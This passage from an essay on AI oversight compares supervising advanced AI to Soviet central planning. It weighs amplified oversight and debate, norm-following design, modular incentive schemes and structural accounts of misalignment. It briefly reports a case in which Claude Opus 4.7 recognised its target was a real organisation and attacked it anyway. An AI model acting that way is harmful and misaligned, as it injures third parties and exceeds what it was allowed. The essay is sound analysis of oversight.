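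Soviet managers knew more about their factories than planners did, but few were much more capable than the planners. A planner who spent a month at the factory with honest accounts could have checked most of what the manager said. An AI system may produce work that no person could assess even with complete records and unlimited time. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental reason why current methods should stop at human ability, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap grows. For such work, the case for a structural cause of oversight failures would be stronger than it was for Soviet planning, unless other AI systems were able to oversee it.

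Critics of planning could also point to a working alternative, the market. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for AI oversight. Customers can refuse bad products only if they recognise them, and outside evaluators often need the company's permission to investigate. Competition between developers makes pausing harder. Removing overseers without replacing them would be worse than keeping poor ones. However, although a society needs an economy, it can decide not to build an AI system it cannot supervise.

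### The case for better overseers

John Wentworth doubts that people can delegate work they cannot judge. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI system to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, would be in the client's position. They would not know what to ask for, and they could not tell a real expert from a confident fraud. They also might not notice that the work had failed, so they could not improve it by trial and error.

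Wentworth accepts that good design prevents many mistakes. He gives the example of an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because the gear and flap levers were identical. Someone solved the problem by attaching a small rubber wheel to the gear lever. But whoever designs such a fix must already understand the mistake. He therefore advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and expects even partial knowledge to help. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon be a true expert on aligning systems much smarter than people. If he is right, some of the failures he predicts would count as structural under the substitution test, because no attainable client could prevent them.

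The usual reply is that checking an idea is easier than having it. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes starting with research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using the results to help with the parts that are harder to judge. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that every field people want to automate has evaluation problems, so many fields will be working on solutions, but it warns that these may come too late or from fields where mistakes matter less. The reply answers Wentworth where errors are visible, but is weaker where a flawed result looks the same as a sound one.

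DeepMind's approach, which it calls amplified oversight, is to give overseers AI help. The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI-written contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but a second system could point out a few suspicious lines for the lawyer to judge. If that criticism is hard to judge, another system can criticise it, which leads to debate.

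Amplified oversight changes the structure to improve the overseer's judgement, since the second system stays when the lawyer leaves. It still needs a judge who can decide the narrower question correctly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be biased even on simple questions, for example towards longer answers or ones that match their own beliefs. They suggest modelling these biases and correcting for them, but that would require knowing which judgements were biased. They also leave out harms from competition and incentives between organisations, and better judgement about a contract or a program is of little use if the company has a strong reason to ignore it.

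### The case for better design

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should build systems able to consult norms outside the reward, because no reward will ever cover everything. In their example, a firm pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks round it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

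Today's language models have learned from a great deal of human writing and can often say what the norm is, but that has not been enough to make them follow it. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real organisation and attacked it anyway. Knowing the norm may not be enough for people either, since the Soviet managers who delivered tractors without engines surely knew what a tractor was for. Norms of this kind work best when someone notices a breach and can punish it, so the proposal still depends on competent overseers.

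In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) compares RLHF to a city without property rights, where a policeman has to supervise every transaction. He would divide an AI system into five modules that compete for computing resources. If one module made up a plausible answer, the module that stores facts would detect the inconsistency, and the first would lose resources. Modules would then keep the most resources by being honest. This is one of the few proposals for something like a market inside an AI system, but the paper does not test it. A module would also escape the penalty when the system does not know the answer to a question, because no stored fact would contradict an invented one. Chai acknowledges that this arrangement cannot be better than its designers and that people would have to monitor it permanently.

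LaCroix makes the broadest case that the failures come from design. He traces misalignment to objectives that leave things out, information overseers lack, and conflicts over whose interests count, and writes that such failures are "driven less by error than by structure". He argues that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was easier to align than a general-purpose chatbot because it had one narrow task and few people had a direct stake in it. He recommends audits, incident reporting and a say for the people a system affects.

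Those measures would have helped in several of the cases from 2026, but each needs someone to carry it out. At OpenAI, an alarm reached people who could have acted on it, and they let the test continue. LaCroix also claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. Partial measures are still often enough to compare two designs, and without any useful measurement, nobody could tell whether his own reforms had worked. An experimenter who knows the right answers to a set of questions can count how many wrong answers reviewers approve under each design, without having to define full alignment.
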